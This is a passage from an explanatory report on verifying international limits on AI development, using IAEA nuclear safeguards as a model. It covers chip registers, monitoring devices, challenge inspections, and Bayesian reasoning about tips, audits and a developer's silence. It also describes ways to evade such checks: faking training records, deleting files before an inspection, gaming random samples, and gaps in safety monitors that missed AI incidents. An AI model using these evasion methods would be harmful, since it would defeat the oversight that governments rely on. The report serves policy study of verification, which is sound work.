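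Even perfect authentication would not remove the bias in what governments choose to share. The US and Israel have strong reasons to report on Iran and little reason to report on their allies. The agency can reject a false document about an adversary, as it did in 2003, but it cannot request a document about an ally if it does not know the document exists. Its own inspections, satellite images and open sources reduce this bias because it can use them in every country.

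### When a state refuses

If a state blocks an inspection or cannot explain a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the Board. Most Board decisions need a simple majority of the members voting. The Board can call on the state to cooperate, set a deadline and finally declare it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It can then refer the case to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot impose penalties such as trade sanctions or authorise force. The Council can do both, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

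Maslov and Ustinov count six states that the Board had reported to the Council by 2020.

| State and year | How the violation came to light | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Postwar inspections, guided by intelligence | Condemned the violation and demanded full disclosure, with sanctions already in place |
| Romania, 1992 | The new government's own report | Nothing |
| North Korea, 1993 | The agency's samples | Called on it to comply; imposed sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006 |
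| Libya, 2004 | Libya's admission | Welcomed its cooperation |
| Iran, 2006 | An opposition group, then inspections | Demanded that it stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | Israeli and US intelligence | Nothing |

The strength of the evidence does not explain these outcomes. The agency had better physical evidence against North Korea in 1993 than it had about weapons work in Iran in 2006, yet only Iran faced UN sanctions within a year. China opposed sanctions on North Korea at the time. Russia and China both voted against referring Syria to the Council, where either could have vetoed action.

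Sanctions have not reliably restored access either. The US and its European allies say the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, but Russia and China dispute this. More than a year later, the bombed sites are still closed to inspectors.

The Board has a few penalties of its own, such as suspending technical assistance or a member's privileges, but they matter only to states that value belonging to the agency. In June 1994 the Board suspended most of its assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

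## Would inspections on the nuclear model work for AI developers?

A body inspecting AI developers could borrow much of the IAEA's method. With several years of preparation, inspectors could probably check what large, declared data centres are doing. They would have more trouble finding small, hidden ones, and neither check would show how dangerous a model is. For example, inspectors could confirm that a company trained a model on 20,000 chips for three months without learning whether the model deceives its users.

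### The nuclear model, part by part

| Part of the nuclear model | What could do the same job for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable material: plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips and the amount of computation they perform | An amount of computation that reliably marks a dangerous model |
| Declarations of material and facilities | Registers of chips and reports of what they run | A duty to declare anything to an international body |
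| Routine inspection with seals, cameras and stocktaking | Inspectors and sensors in data centres, and repeat runs of declared work | Tested equipment and an inspectorate |
| Intelligence from member states | The same national agencies, plus informants | A body to receive it, and physical traces to confirm it |
| Referral to the Board and the Security Council | A council of governments | A council with authority over AI development |

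Chips are the closest match to nuclear material because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the November 2025 draft treaty against superintelligence, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China is building its own supply chain, but a chip factory would still be much harder to hide than a program. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, argues that the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) are all harder to control.

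Chips are a poorer match for nuclear material when a treaty has to set a limit. The IAEA can plan around 8 kg of plutonium because physics fixes roughly how much a bomb needs. The draft treaty sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would prohibit runs above 10^24, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Its drafters call these numbers guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

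The right threshold also keeps falling, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, 8 kg today would become about 100 g in four years. For AI, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today could by then take roughly 10^22. To slow this trend, the draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms. It also lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the US and China both approve it.

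### Why AI is harder to inspect

Stocktaking works for plutonium because theft reduces the stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, so an inspector who finds the weights where the company said they would be has learned nothing about other copies. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Seals and cameras can give inspectors continuity of knowledge about chips, but not about the software that runs on them.

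AI also leaves no equivalent of the uranium dust that has exposed secret nuclear work. Unless something recorded its activity, a chip that ran a prohibited job last month looks the same as one that did not. Even if an intelligence service correctly reported a secret training run, inspectors who arrived a month later might have no physical way to confirm it.

Nuclear safeguards bind governments, which usually own or license the plants. The evidence about AI belongs to private companies, and a government may not know enough to make a complete declaration. One company often owns the data centre while another trains the model in it, so inspectors who found a violation would have to work out which company was responsible and whether its government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring data-centre operators and governments to report violations they could reasonably have detected, so that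 a failure to report would count as a sign of complicity.

Timing is another difficulty, because the IAEA draws its conclusions about each state once a year, whereas a company can start and finish a frontier training run within a few months. The draft treaty sets much shorter deadlines. A government accused by another member would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation.

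The hardest problem is that inspectors would have to examine the information companies need to keep secret. An inspector who reads a company's training code may remember the idea that makes it work, whereas a nuclear inspector can count fuel rods without taking any uranium away. Harack and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, which has limited earlier agreements too. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective inspections could have exposed the trade secrets of biotechnology companies.

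Armed forces also worry that a list of their data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built into shipping containers. Inspectors could examine a container and fit monitoring equipment before the owner moved the container to an undisclosed location. Other governments would then have to trust equipment they could no longer visit.

### Checking declared computer use

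A check on declared computing would start with a register. Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

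The 16-chip limit is low enough to make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors could check the register by tracing a random sample of chips from the factory to their current owners. Tracing would be harder for the millions of chips that companies sold before anyone kept a register.

Registers show where chips are but not what they are doing, so Baker and colleagues propose attaching network taps, which would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. The draft treaty would therefore let inspectors limit the capacity of the connections between chips, so that a cluster could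 serve customers but not train a large model.

Companies would worry that these devices could spy on them or sabotage their machines. Both sides would need to review the designs, watch the manufacturing and take apart a random sample. The devices could also stay disconnected from the internet.

Inspectors could then check whether a company had described its work honestly by repeating some of it:

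1. The company declares a training run, including its code and data, and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a hash of each file at the time, so it cannot change the record later.
2. The inspectors choose some segments of the run at random.
3. They load the copy saved at the start of each segment onto a trusted computer and repeat the training.
4. They compare the result with the next saved copy, allowing for the small differences that can arise when chips repeat a calculation.

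If a company has falsified a fraction *f* of the segments and inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance that they repeat at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 300 repeats, that chance is 95% if 1% of the segments are false and 26% if 0.1% are. A company might also construct a false record that passes the comparison, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better tests for such records.

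Repeating declared work cannot reveal a job that the company never declared. For that, inspectors would need something like the IAEA's calculation of missing plutonium:

unaccounted computer time = total chip time − time on declared work − confirmed idle time

A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days available in 30 days. If the inspectors' measurements are off by 1%, they could miss 30,000 chip-days. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that is enough for about 10^24 operations, so the company could hide a run at the treaty's limit every month. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of plutonium.

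Baker and colleagues make the task easier by targeting only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at the same speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations. Methods that reliably detect projects of that size could still miss smaller runs that the draft treaty prohibits.

Inspectors would also need somewhere to repeat the work without taking a company's code away. Confidential computing is one option. Another is a small, jointly controlled computer centre where the inspectors own and run the machines while the company guards the building and checks everything that leaves. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and secure together.

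### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combined these methods with others in a framework based partly on the IAEA's. Inspectors would have to establish that companies did the work they declared, that the work followed the rules, that known clusters did nothing else of importance, and that there were no hidden clusters. A company that wants to cheat will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the system is roughly as reliable as its weakest check.

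They then describe six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Engineers develop tamper-proof designs that outsiders can vet, and chipmakers adopt them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Engineers build suitable taps and software that can recognise undeclared work |
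| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use and other signals with the declared work, and repeat samples of it | Researchers learn to predict a job's power use and detect faked records; manufacturers produce sensors and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Governments agree on protection and safe contact with inspectors |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Both sides agree on the questions |
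| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Little, for states with strong agencies |

Governments could start using the last three layers soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. The first three would probably be easy to get around until engineers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related hardware security.

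Replacing insecure chips could cost $120 billion, which Baker and colleagues calculate from four million H100s at $30,000 each. Network taps and sensors avoid most of this expense because technicians could add some versions to existing machines. Research on these devices has received far less money. One programme received $4.1 million in 2024, and another funder announced an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for similar work.

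Where data centres are hidden, the layers are less independent than they appear, because nobody can attach a sensor to a building they have not found. The technical layers address this by tracking chips from the factory or, as in Buterin's design, by making chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed. Both methods depend on governments having found the factories and, for older chips, the existing clusters. Intelligence agencies, informants and inspectors do most of that work. But the personnel layers do strengthen the technical ones, because a company needs people to tamper with a sensor, and any of them might report it.

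### The choices governments would face

Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that companies can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. On these assumptions, they conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, though rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify.

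Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, partly because older factories could make them. New features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's machines. Several months looks optimistic for a worldwide system. Baker and colleagues say precise measurement might require one device for every chip, and NVIDIA alone expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024. Harack and colleagues also estimate that the work needed before full-scale verification would take at least a year, and perhaps a few.

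Equipment would not settle everything. Their report sets out seven choices for governments negotiating an agreement:

- which stages to cover, such as training a model, adjusting it or using it
- whether to build enforcement into the system
- how certain they need to be, and what they will pay for greater certainty
- how gradually to introduce the rules, and how long to wait before checking an activity
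- whether automated checks are enough or people must also judge
- where to put the computers that do the checking
- how much hardware to cover, including older chips and gaming processors

Delayed inspections are a particular problem for a body that can order a pause. A company might accept an inspection of its training code after six months, when the methods are less valuable. The body could still punish a violation then, but the evidence would come too late for it to decide each week whether computers may keep running.

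The location of the checking computers matters most if an agreement collapses, because the government hosting the neutral data centre could seize it and any secrets inside. Harack and colleagues see the number of choices to negotiate as a reason for cautious optimism, since governments can trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

### Challenge inspections in the draft treaty

The draft treaty relies heavily on national intelligence. An information division in its technical body would collect declarations, informants' reports and whatever members' intelligence agencies chose to share, but would have no spies of its own. Scher and colleagues consider an international spy service unprecedented and unnecessary, because governments that fear superintelligence already have strong reason to watch each other. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring, including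 by satellite, or deliberately hide activities from it.

If this information pointed to a suspicious site, any member could request a challenge inspection. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| | Draft AI treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request an inspection | Any member | Any member |
| Who can stop it | Either the US or China, by withholding consent | Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours |
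| When inspectors get in | Within 24 hours of the council's decision | Within 108 hours of reaching the country |
| Limits | 20 a year in each member's territory | 84 hours per inspection, unless the host agrees to more |
| Choice of inspectors | Both the accuser and the accused must approve the team | The organisation's Director-General chooses from an approved list |

The AI treaty would get inspectors inside much faster, but only if no country with a veto objected. The US could block an inspection in California, and China could block one in Shenzhen. Under the chemical treaty, a country could not vote on its own case and would need 31 other council members to vote against an inspection to stop it. Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes because they doubt that either power would join without them. They are probably right, but the vetoes mean that the treaty's strongest inspection power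 would work best against countries with the least advanced AI.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) acknowledges that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection. One likely reason is the political risk, since a government that accuses another and finds nothing embarrasses itself and may be accused in return. The threat of inspection may have discouraged some violations, but nobody can measure that. An AI inspection body could lower the political risk by choosing some sites at random, so that a visit would not always imply an accusation.

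The cap of 20 inspections a year seems reasonable for large data centres, which are expensive and conspicuous, but it is very low for small clusters. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each exceed the treaty's limit for undeclared equipment, and they could fit in almost any office building.

Twenty-four hours' warning also gives a violator time to remove or destroy evidence. Under the draft, officials could watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles as they leave, which would make it hard to remove thousands of chips. But the company could still delete files or send them elsewhere over the network. The body would need the power to cut or monitor the site's connections as soon as it announced the inspection, as well as earlier hashes and sensor readings to compare with whatever remained.

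### Managed access in a data centre

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection can protect secrets through managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present, or ask inspectors to pick some rooms at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has nothing prohibited there.

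Chemical weapons inspectors can accept a good deal of concealment because the weapons leave residues. If a host covers a control panel, inspectors can still take a sample from the pipe beside it. In a data centre, logging off the computers would hide the evidence they came to see.

Nuclear-style inspections of AI developers would have to give inspectors access to the computers while limiting what they learn from them. Inspectors might choose 50 servers at random and run a program that both sides had approved. The program would report only a few agreed facts, such as whether the servers had taken part in a training run above 10^24 operations in the past 90 days. This resembles a chemical test that reports only whether a listed substance is present. But chemical laboratories can rely on well-tested instruments, while the AI program would depend on records that the host might have altered.

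### What data-centre inspections would miss

Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, asks in his 2026 paper how governments could enforce its ban on research into more powerful AI. Inspectors who look only for large data centres would miss much of that research. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, another drafter, of the new algorithms used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations in total.

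Both figures fall below the draft treaty's limits. A team could legally own a cluster of that size without declaring it and run the experiments without approval, although the research itself would be illegal. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide.

But small experiments are often not enough, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at large scale. A secret team would eventually want a big cluster, which inspectors could be monitoring. Scher suggests reviewing the code of every large training run for undeclared methods. This would catch a company that made a discovery in a hidden laboratory and then tried to use it in a monitored data centre.

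It would not catch one that had a secret data centre as well, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The danger grows as AI takes over more research. Today a secret project needs rare experts, who may leave, boast or inform on it. Once a model can do their work, the project may need only chips and a copy of the model.

Scher lists 28 methods that could help enforce the research ban. For covert projects, he puts most weight on informants and intelligence, the same sources that exposed much of what the IAEA's routine inspections missed. For known companies, he favours automated review of their code and of the work their models do. Testing released models could also help, because an unexplained jump in ability might be a sign of secret research, but a company could avoid this test by keeping its best model hidden.

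Making the research a crime would probably discourage most people even if inspectors could not find every laboratory. Scher informally estimates that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

This gap matters for a pause on hardware alone, such as Buterin's. If research continued at its historical pace during a two-year pause, developers could get about nine times as much from the same chips once the pause ended. Research would probably slow down with most of the world's computers unavailable, but the first training runs afterward could still produce models much more capable than any the body had evaluated before the pause.

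### Who would control the inspections

In September 2026, leaders from 21 of the roughly 190 UN member countries, along with the European Commission, jointly called for international action on AI. For inspections, the number of supporters matters less than where the chips and companies are. A coalition without the US or China could set up an inspectorate and test its equipment at home, but it would need the absent country's permission to enter the most important data centres.

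Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, objects to global control of AI, even though advocates of such control often cite his agency as their model. The AI treaty's drafters concede that it would give up useful advances in AI, hurt industry, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate information and power. Equipment that can identify a prohibited training run might help a government monitor political opponents, and a system for switching off dangerous computers could be used to shut down a rival's economy.

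Supporters of inspections reply that governments will not restrain their own companies if they cannot tell whether other governments are doing the same. Harack and colleagues note that the IAEA's safeguards made trade in civilian nuclear technology easier, because exporters gained some assurance that buyers would not use it for weapons. They also acknowledge a pessimistic reading of history, in which governments have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. Governments gave up biological weapons partly because they considered nuclear weapons more useful.

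Governments that agree on the need for inspections may still disagree about who should interpret the results. A study of 128 arms-control agreements examines who gains the power to contest verification findings. The draft AI treaty would divide that power very unequally. The US and China would receive all the technical body's information, run their own investigations and decide together whether anyone had broken the rules. Other members could raise concerns and request inspections, but the US and China would choose which of those members saw sensitive evidence.

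Baker and colleagues argue that a third country could still have some confidence in such a system, because the US and China each have a strong interest in exposing the other's violations. This rivalry would protect other countries less well when both powers wanted the same result. If they jointly accused India of hiding a data centre, India could dispute the charge, but the US and China would also decide the case. The procedure would be fairer if the accused country had a right to see the evidence and have independent experts examine it.

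Only governments could bring a dispute under the draft treaty, so a developer accused of concealing a training run would depend on its home government to challenge the finding.

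## What can the body conclude when the evidence is partial or missing?

An international body deciding on a pause would rarely have all the evidence it wanted. It might have an audit that found nothing, a tip that nobody could confirm and a developer that refused to answer. It can still judge how much each of these should change its view if it can estimate how often the same thing would happen at an honest company. Nobody has measured those rates for AI developers, so the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

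### Updating a suspicion

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability. The odds after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. As a formula:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

H is the suspicion that a developer is hiding a dangerous model, E is the new evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E.

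Suppose the body initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a model. An audit would catch a hidden model 60% of the time and would never accuse an honest developer. Out of 1,000 such developers, 100 are hiding a model. The audit catches 60 of them and passes the other 40, along with all 900 honest developers. So 40 of the 940 developers that pass are hiding a model, and a clean audit lowers the body's estimate from 10% to about 4%.

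A denial without evidence barely lowers the suspicion that a company is guilty, because guilty companies issue denials too. If 98 of 100 guilty companies and all 900 honest ones deny the charge, the suspicion falls only from 10% to 9.8%. Agreeing to an audit can be equally weak evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that the public may be falsely reassured if a company announces that it took part in an assessment but leaves out the findings.

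Now suppose an employee sends a tip in 30% of cases where a company is hiding a model and in 2% of cases where it is not. Among the 1,000 developers, that makes 30 true tips and 18 false ones, so a tip raises the probability that a company is hiding a model from 10% to about 63%. If auditors then visit all 48 companies, they catch 18 of the 30 that are hiding one. The other 12 pass, along with the 18 honest companies, so there is still a 40% chance that a company that passed is hiding a model. The audit is as accurate as before, but passing it is less reassuring because the tip had already made a hidden model much more likely.

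Hearing nothing from employees would lower the original 10% probability of guilt only to about 7%, because 70% of guilty companies would produce no tip. Even when a tip is real, wrongdoing can take a long time to stop. Beri and Baker could find an end date for 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing, all of which had a whistleblower. The wrongdoing in those cases typically lasted about three years.

The results depend heavily on the assumed rates, as these illustrative figures show.

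| Assumptions | After a clean audit alone | After a tip alone | After a tip and a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4% | 63% | 40% |
| Starting suspicion of 1% | 0.4% | 13% | 6% |
| Starting suspicion of 30% | 15% | 87% | 72% |
| Audit catches 90% | 1% | 63% | 14% |
| Audit catches 20% | 8% | 63% | 57% |
| False tips in 10% of honest cases | 4% | 25% | 12% |
| False tips in 0.5% of honest cases | 4% | 87% | 73% |

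The body could measure some of these rates. A cooperating company could plant a fault for auditors to find, and the body could record how many tips turned out to be false. The starting suspicion is harder to settle because it depends on how far each government trusts the developer. Two members who began with suspicions of 1% and 30% would end at 6% and 72% after the same tip and audit. The body should publish results for a range of starting suspicions so that members can see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the company.

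### Several tips from one source

A second tip is worth as much as the first only if it is independent. Two independent tips would raise the suspicion from 10% to 96%. If the second informant is just repeating the first, the suspicion should stay at 63%. Many cases will fall in between. For example, if a second tip follows the first in 80% of true cases and, because rumours spread in an office, in 60% of false ones, it raises the suspicion from 63% to about 69%.

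This favours a rule that counts all tips from one source as one. The rule would protect developers from a rival who plants the same story with several people. It would also apply to tips from governments, since the forged letters about Niger would have been no more reliable if three intelligence services had passed them on. But the rule can discount real corroboration if inspectors treat two engineers who know each other as one source, because each may have seen a different part of the same hidden project. Inspectors would also have to ask informants how they know something, which is difficult through an anonymous channel. A reasonable compromise is to give a second tip extra weight only if it contains a new detail that inspectors can check.

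Audits can share a source of error too. Two independent clean audits would lower the original suspicion from 10% to under 2%, but if both teams used the same tests, the second might miss what the first missed.

### What a random sample can show

Random checks can cover a company's whole list of training runs as well as segments of a single run. If a company declares *N* training runs, *k* of them falsely, and inspectors check *m*, the chance of finding at least one false run is

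1 − C(*N* − *k*, *m*) ÷ C(*N*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which studies how to inspect satellites for nuclear warheads, compares this kind of sampling to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back.

Suppose a company declares 200 runs, two of them false, and inspectors check 40 at random. The chance that they miss both is (160 × 159) ÷ (200 × 199), or about 64%, so they have about a 36% chance of finding at least one. If a check exposes a false run only 80% of the time, that chance falls to 29%. Even with perfect checks, inspectors would need to examine 155 runs to raise it to 95%. If 20 runs were false, a sample of 40 would include at least one about 99% of the time. Sampling is therefore likely to expose widespread falsification, but it can easily miss a single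 false run, even if that run is the most important one.

The sample also has to be random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to stop a company from choosing it. The company first registers a hash of every item with several independent servers. Seconds later, a public network that neither side controls issues a random number, which determines the items the company must reveal. A company could cheat by registering the same data several times and showing only the sample with the fewest bad items. If ten of 1,000 items were bad and the sample covered 10%, five attempts would raise the company's chance of hiding all ten from 35% to 88%. The servers therefore accept only one registration under each agreed name.

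Even a perfect sample of declared runs cannot include undeclared ones. Karamuk and colleagues note that election auditors face the same limit and rely on a separate audit to address it. For AI, the separate check could start from the supply of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of a hidden cluster, though the limit is very high.

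An incident log is also a sample, and usually not a random one. *Deviant Machines* (2026) uses the term "dark figure" from criminology, where it means crimes that never enter the record. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. If a model caused five separate incidents and monitors saw a random 20% of its activity, they would miss all five about a third of the time. Legal definitions also keep incidents out of official records. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but *Deviant Machines* finds that nearly all the incidents it discusses appear to fall outside the state's definition. A body could therefore conclude very little from an absence of reports under that law.

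### When silence is bad news

The body may still learn something from a developer's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose closed boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can leave the label blank but cannot lie. A customer who sees "at least six apples" should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, the customer should assume that a box with a blank label is empty.

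Economists call this argument unravelling, because one seller after another does better by disclosing than by staying silent. Suppose four developers have tested their models and found a 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% chance of losing control of them. If all four stay silent, the body assumes the average, 9%, for each. The developers with 1% and 5% do better by publishing. The average for the remaining two is then 15%, so the developer with 10% publishes too, and everyone can infer that the last one has the worst result.

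Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion and applied it to regulated firms as well as salesmen. A regulator should respond to missing information with "extreme skepticism", which leaves the firm with no better strategy than full disclosure. He also considered an audience that can absorb only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the audience should assume that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer ran 20 safety tests and published five scores, the lowest being 80, the body should assume that the other 15 scores were 80 or below.

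The body can reason this way only if it knows that the developer ran 20 tests. Milgrom acknowledges that his main result in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In practice, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has any evidence to hide. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye used this uncertainty to help explain why managers withhold earnings forecasts that would affect their company's share price. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) shows that the uncertainty leads to partial disclosure, because investors cannot tell managers who know nothing from managers with bad news.

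Selective publication can have a large effect. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, a test always detects the danger, and developers publish every good result and no bad ones.

| Share of developers that have run the test | Chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 20% | 12% |

When few developers have run a test, the body can infer almost nothing from a company's silence about it. It can infer more if it finds out which tests exist. OpenAI's alignment evaluation, for example, should produce a score for every model in internal use, so refusing to share that score is more suspicious than silence about a test that nobody is known to have run.

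Unravelling also assumes that disclosure has no downside. A developer may have to reveal training methods or an attack on software to prove its good news, and a safe developer might decide to stay silent instead. If every developer has run the test but 30% of those with good results keep them secret, the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous falls from 100% to 27%. A company may also not know what its audience wants to hear, an obstacle described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). For example, a high score on a hacking test might attract customers but alarm a regulator.

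If a developer's home government forbids it to answer, its silence is not evidence about the model, because developers of safe and dangerous models would be equally silent. The body would then have to ask the government for its reasons.

Sellers often withhold unfavourable information about their products. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites research on food labels, where makers of healthier products disclosed voluntarily and others often did not until the law required it. It argues that AI suppliers can likewise publicise favourable benchmarks and say little about safety risks.

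### Counting a refusal against a developer

A court draws an adverse inference when it assumes that evidence a party withholds would have hurt that party's case. In 1999 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered such an inference in a dispute over aircraft subsidies. Brazil accused Canada of subsidising exports. When the panel hearing the case asked for details of how a state agency had financed one sale, Canada refused to provide them. It argued that Brazil had not yet made a sufficient case and that the panel's confidentiality rules were inadequate.

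The Appellate Body rejected both of Canada's excuses. If a country could decide for itself whether its accuser had made a case, it could prevent any panel from finding the facts. Canada had also proposed the confidentiality rules itself, and the panel had adopted them with one change. The judges held that a panel may draw an adverse inference as an ordinary conclusion from the facts, not as a punishment. They said they might well have drawn one in this case, but they let the panel's decision not to do so stand.

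Following that ruling, a body dealing with AI developers could count a refusal against a developer only if the evidence probably existed, the developer probably had it, it was relevant and not public, and the developer had no acceptable reason to withhold it. Bayes' rule shows why the reason matters. If half of guilty companies refuse access and only 10% of honest ones do, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 36%. If 40% of honest companies also refuse, to protect trade secrets, it rises only to 12%. Offering a secure room and a strict confidentiality agreement would make a refusal stronger evidence of guilt, because honest companies would have less reason to refuse.

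The case for the rule is that a developer could otherwise benefit from hiding the worst evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) recognised that a state harmed by another often cannot get direct proof and should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". The court was more cautious in a later case, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide and Serbia supplied edited minutes of its defence council. According to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, Bosnia's lawyer said the court declined to demand the full text because it already had enough evidence. The *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* argues that the court should have required unedited copies or, failing that, drawn inferences more freely. A body reading a heavily redacted safety report would also have to decide whether to demand the full text and how freely to draw inferences without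 it.

An investigator with an interest in the outcome can abuse the rule. Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada* describes a dispute over American duties on Canadian paper. When US officials discovered an alleged subsidy that a company had not disclosed, they treated the company as uncooperative, assumed the worst and raised the duty. A WTO panel found the practice improper. An AI body could likewise ask for far more than it needed and treat any omission as evidence of guilt. It should have to say in advance what it expects the missing evidence to show, and let the developer explain a refusal to someone other than the investigators. Even then, a refusal is better grounds for a closer look than for a pause. North Korea's refusal in 1993, for example, did not reveal how much plutonium it had.

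### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. As the WTO judges pointed out, this is a separate question from what to infer. Members could all agree on a 40% chance of a hidden model and still disagree about whether to act.

If the body must prove that a danger is more likely than not, it cannot order a pause when it puts the probability at 40%. This standard protects companies and their customers from losing their computers on a suspicion, and in a design like Buterin's it also protects every other developer. But it favours the side that holds the evidence, since a developer can win by keeping the proof just below that standard.

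If the developer must prove safety instead, it no longer benefits from withholding evidence. Scher and colleagues support caution, arguing that accepting even a 10% chance of human extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how society treats other risks. But nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe, and no company can prove that it has no secret data centre, so a pause might never end under a strict version of this rule.

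The standard of proof can reflect the cost of each mistake. Suppose a needless pause costs *C*, and failing to pause when a developer is hiding a dangerous model causes damage *D* that a pause would have prevented. If *p* is the probability of a hidden model, a pause is worthwhile when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If the damage would be 19 times the harm from a needless pause, the threshold is 5%. The body would then pause on the original 10% suspicion, but not after a clean audit had lowered it to 4%. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and even the 40% suspicion that remained after a tip and a clean audit would not justify a pause. Governments will disagree about the size of both harms, but setting the threshold this way at least forces them to state their assumptions.

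A fairer division of the burden of proof would make each side responsible for what it can find out. The developer would have to account for its declared chips, produce its test results and explain discrepancies, while the body would have to produce evidence of anything hidden elsewhere.

When findings are ambiguous, the body also has options short of a worldwide pause, and Baker and colleagues list several in rising order of severity. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate one site or team more closely, or use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the company switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation. This would stop any violation on the declared machines, but it would be very disruptive and would not affect a hidden cluster. Governments could also impose part of a penalty, to deter a company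 from building up a serious violation out of many small, ambiguous ones. Moving step by step takes time, however, and a training run may finish while inspectors are still asking for clarification.

### When bad news is punished

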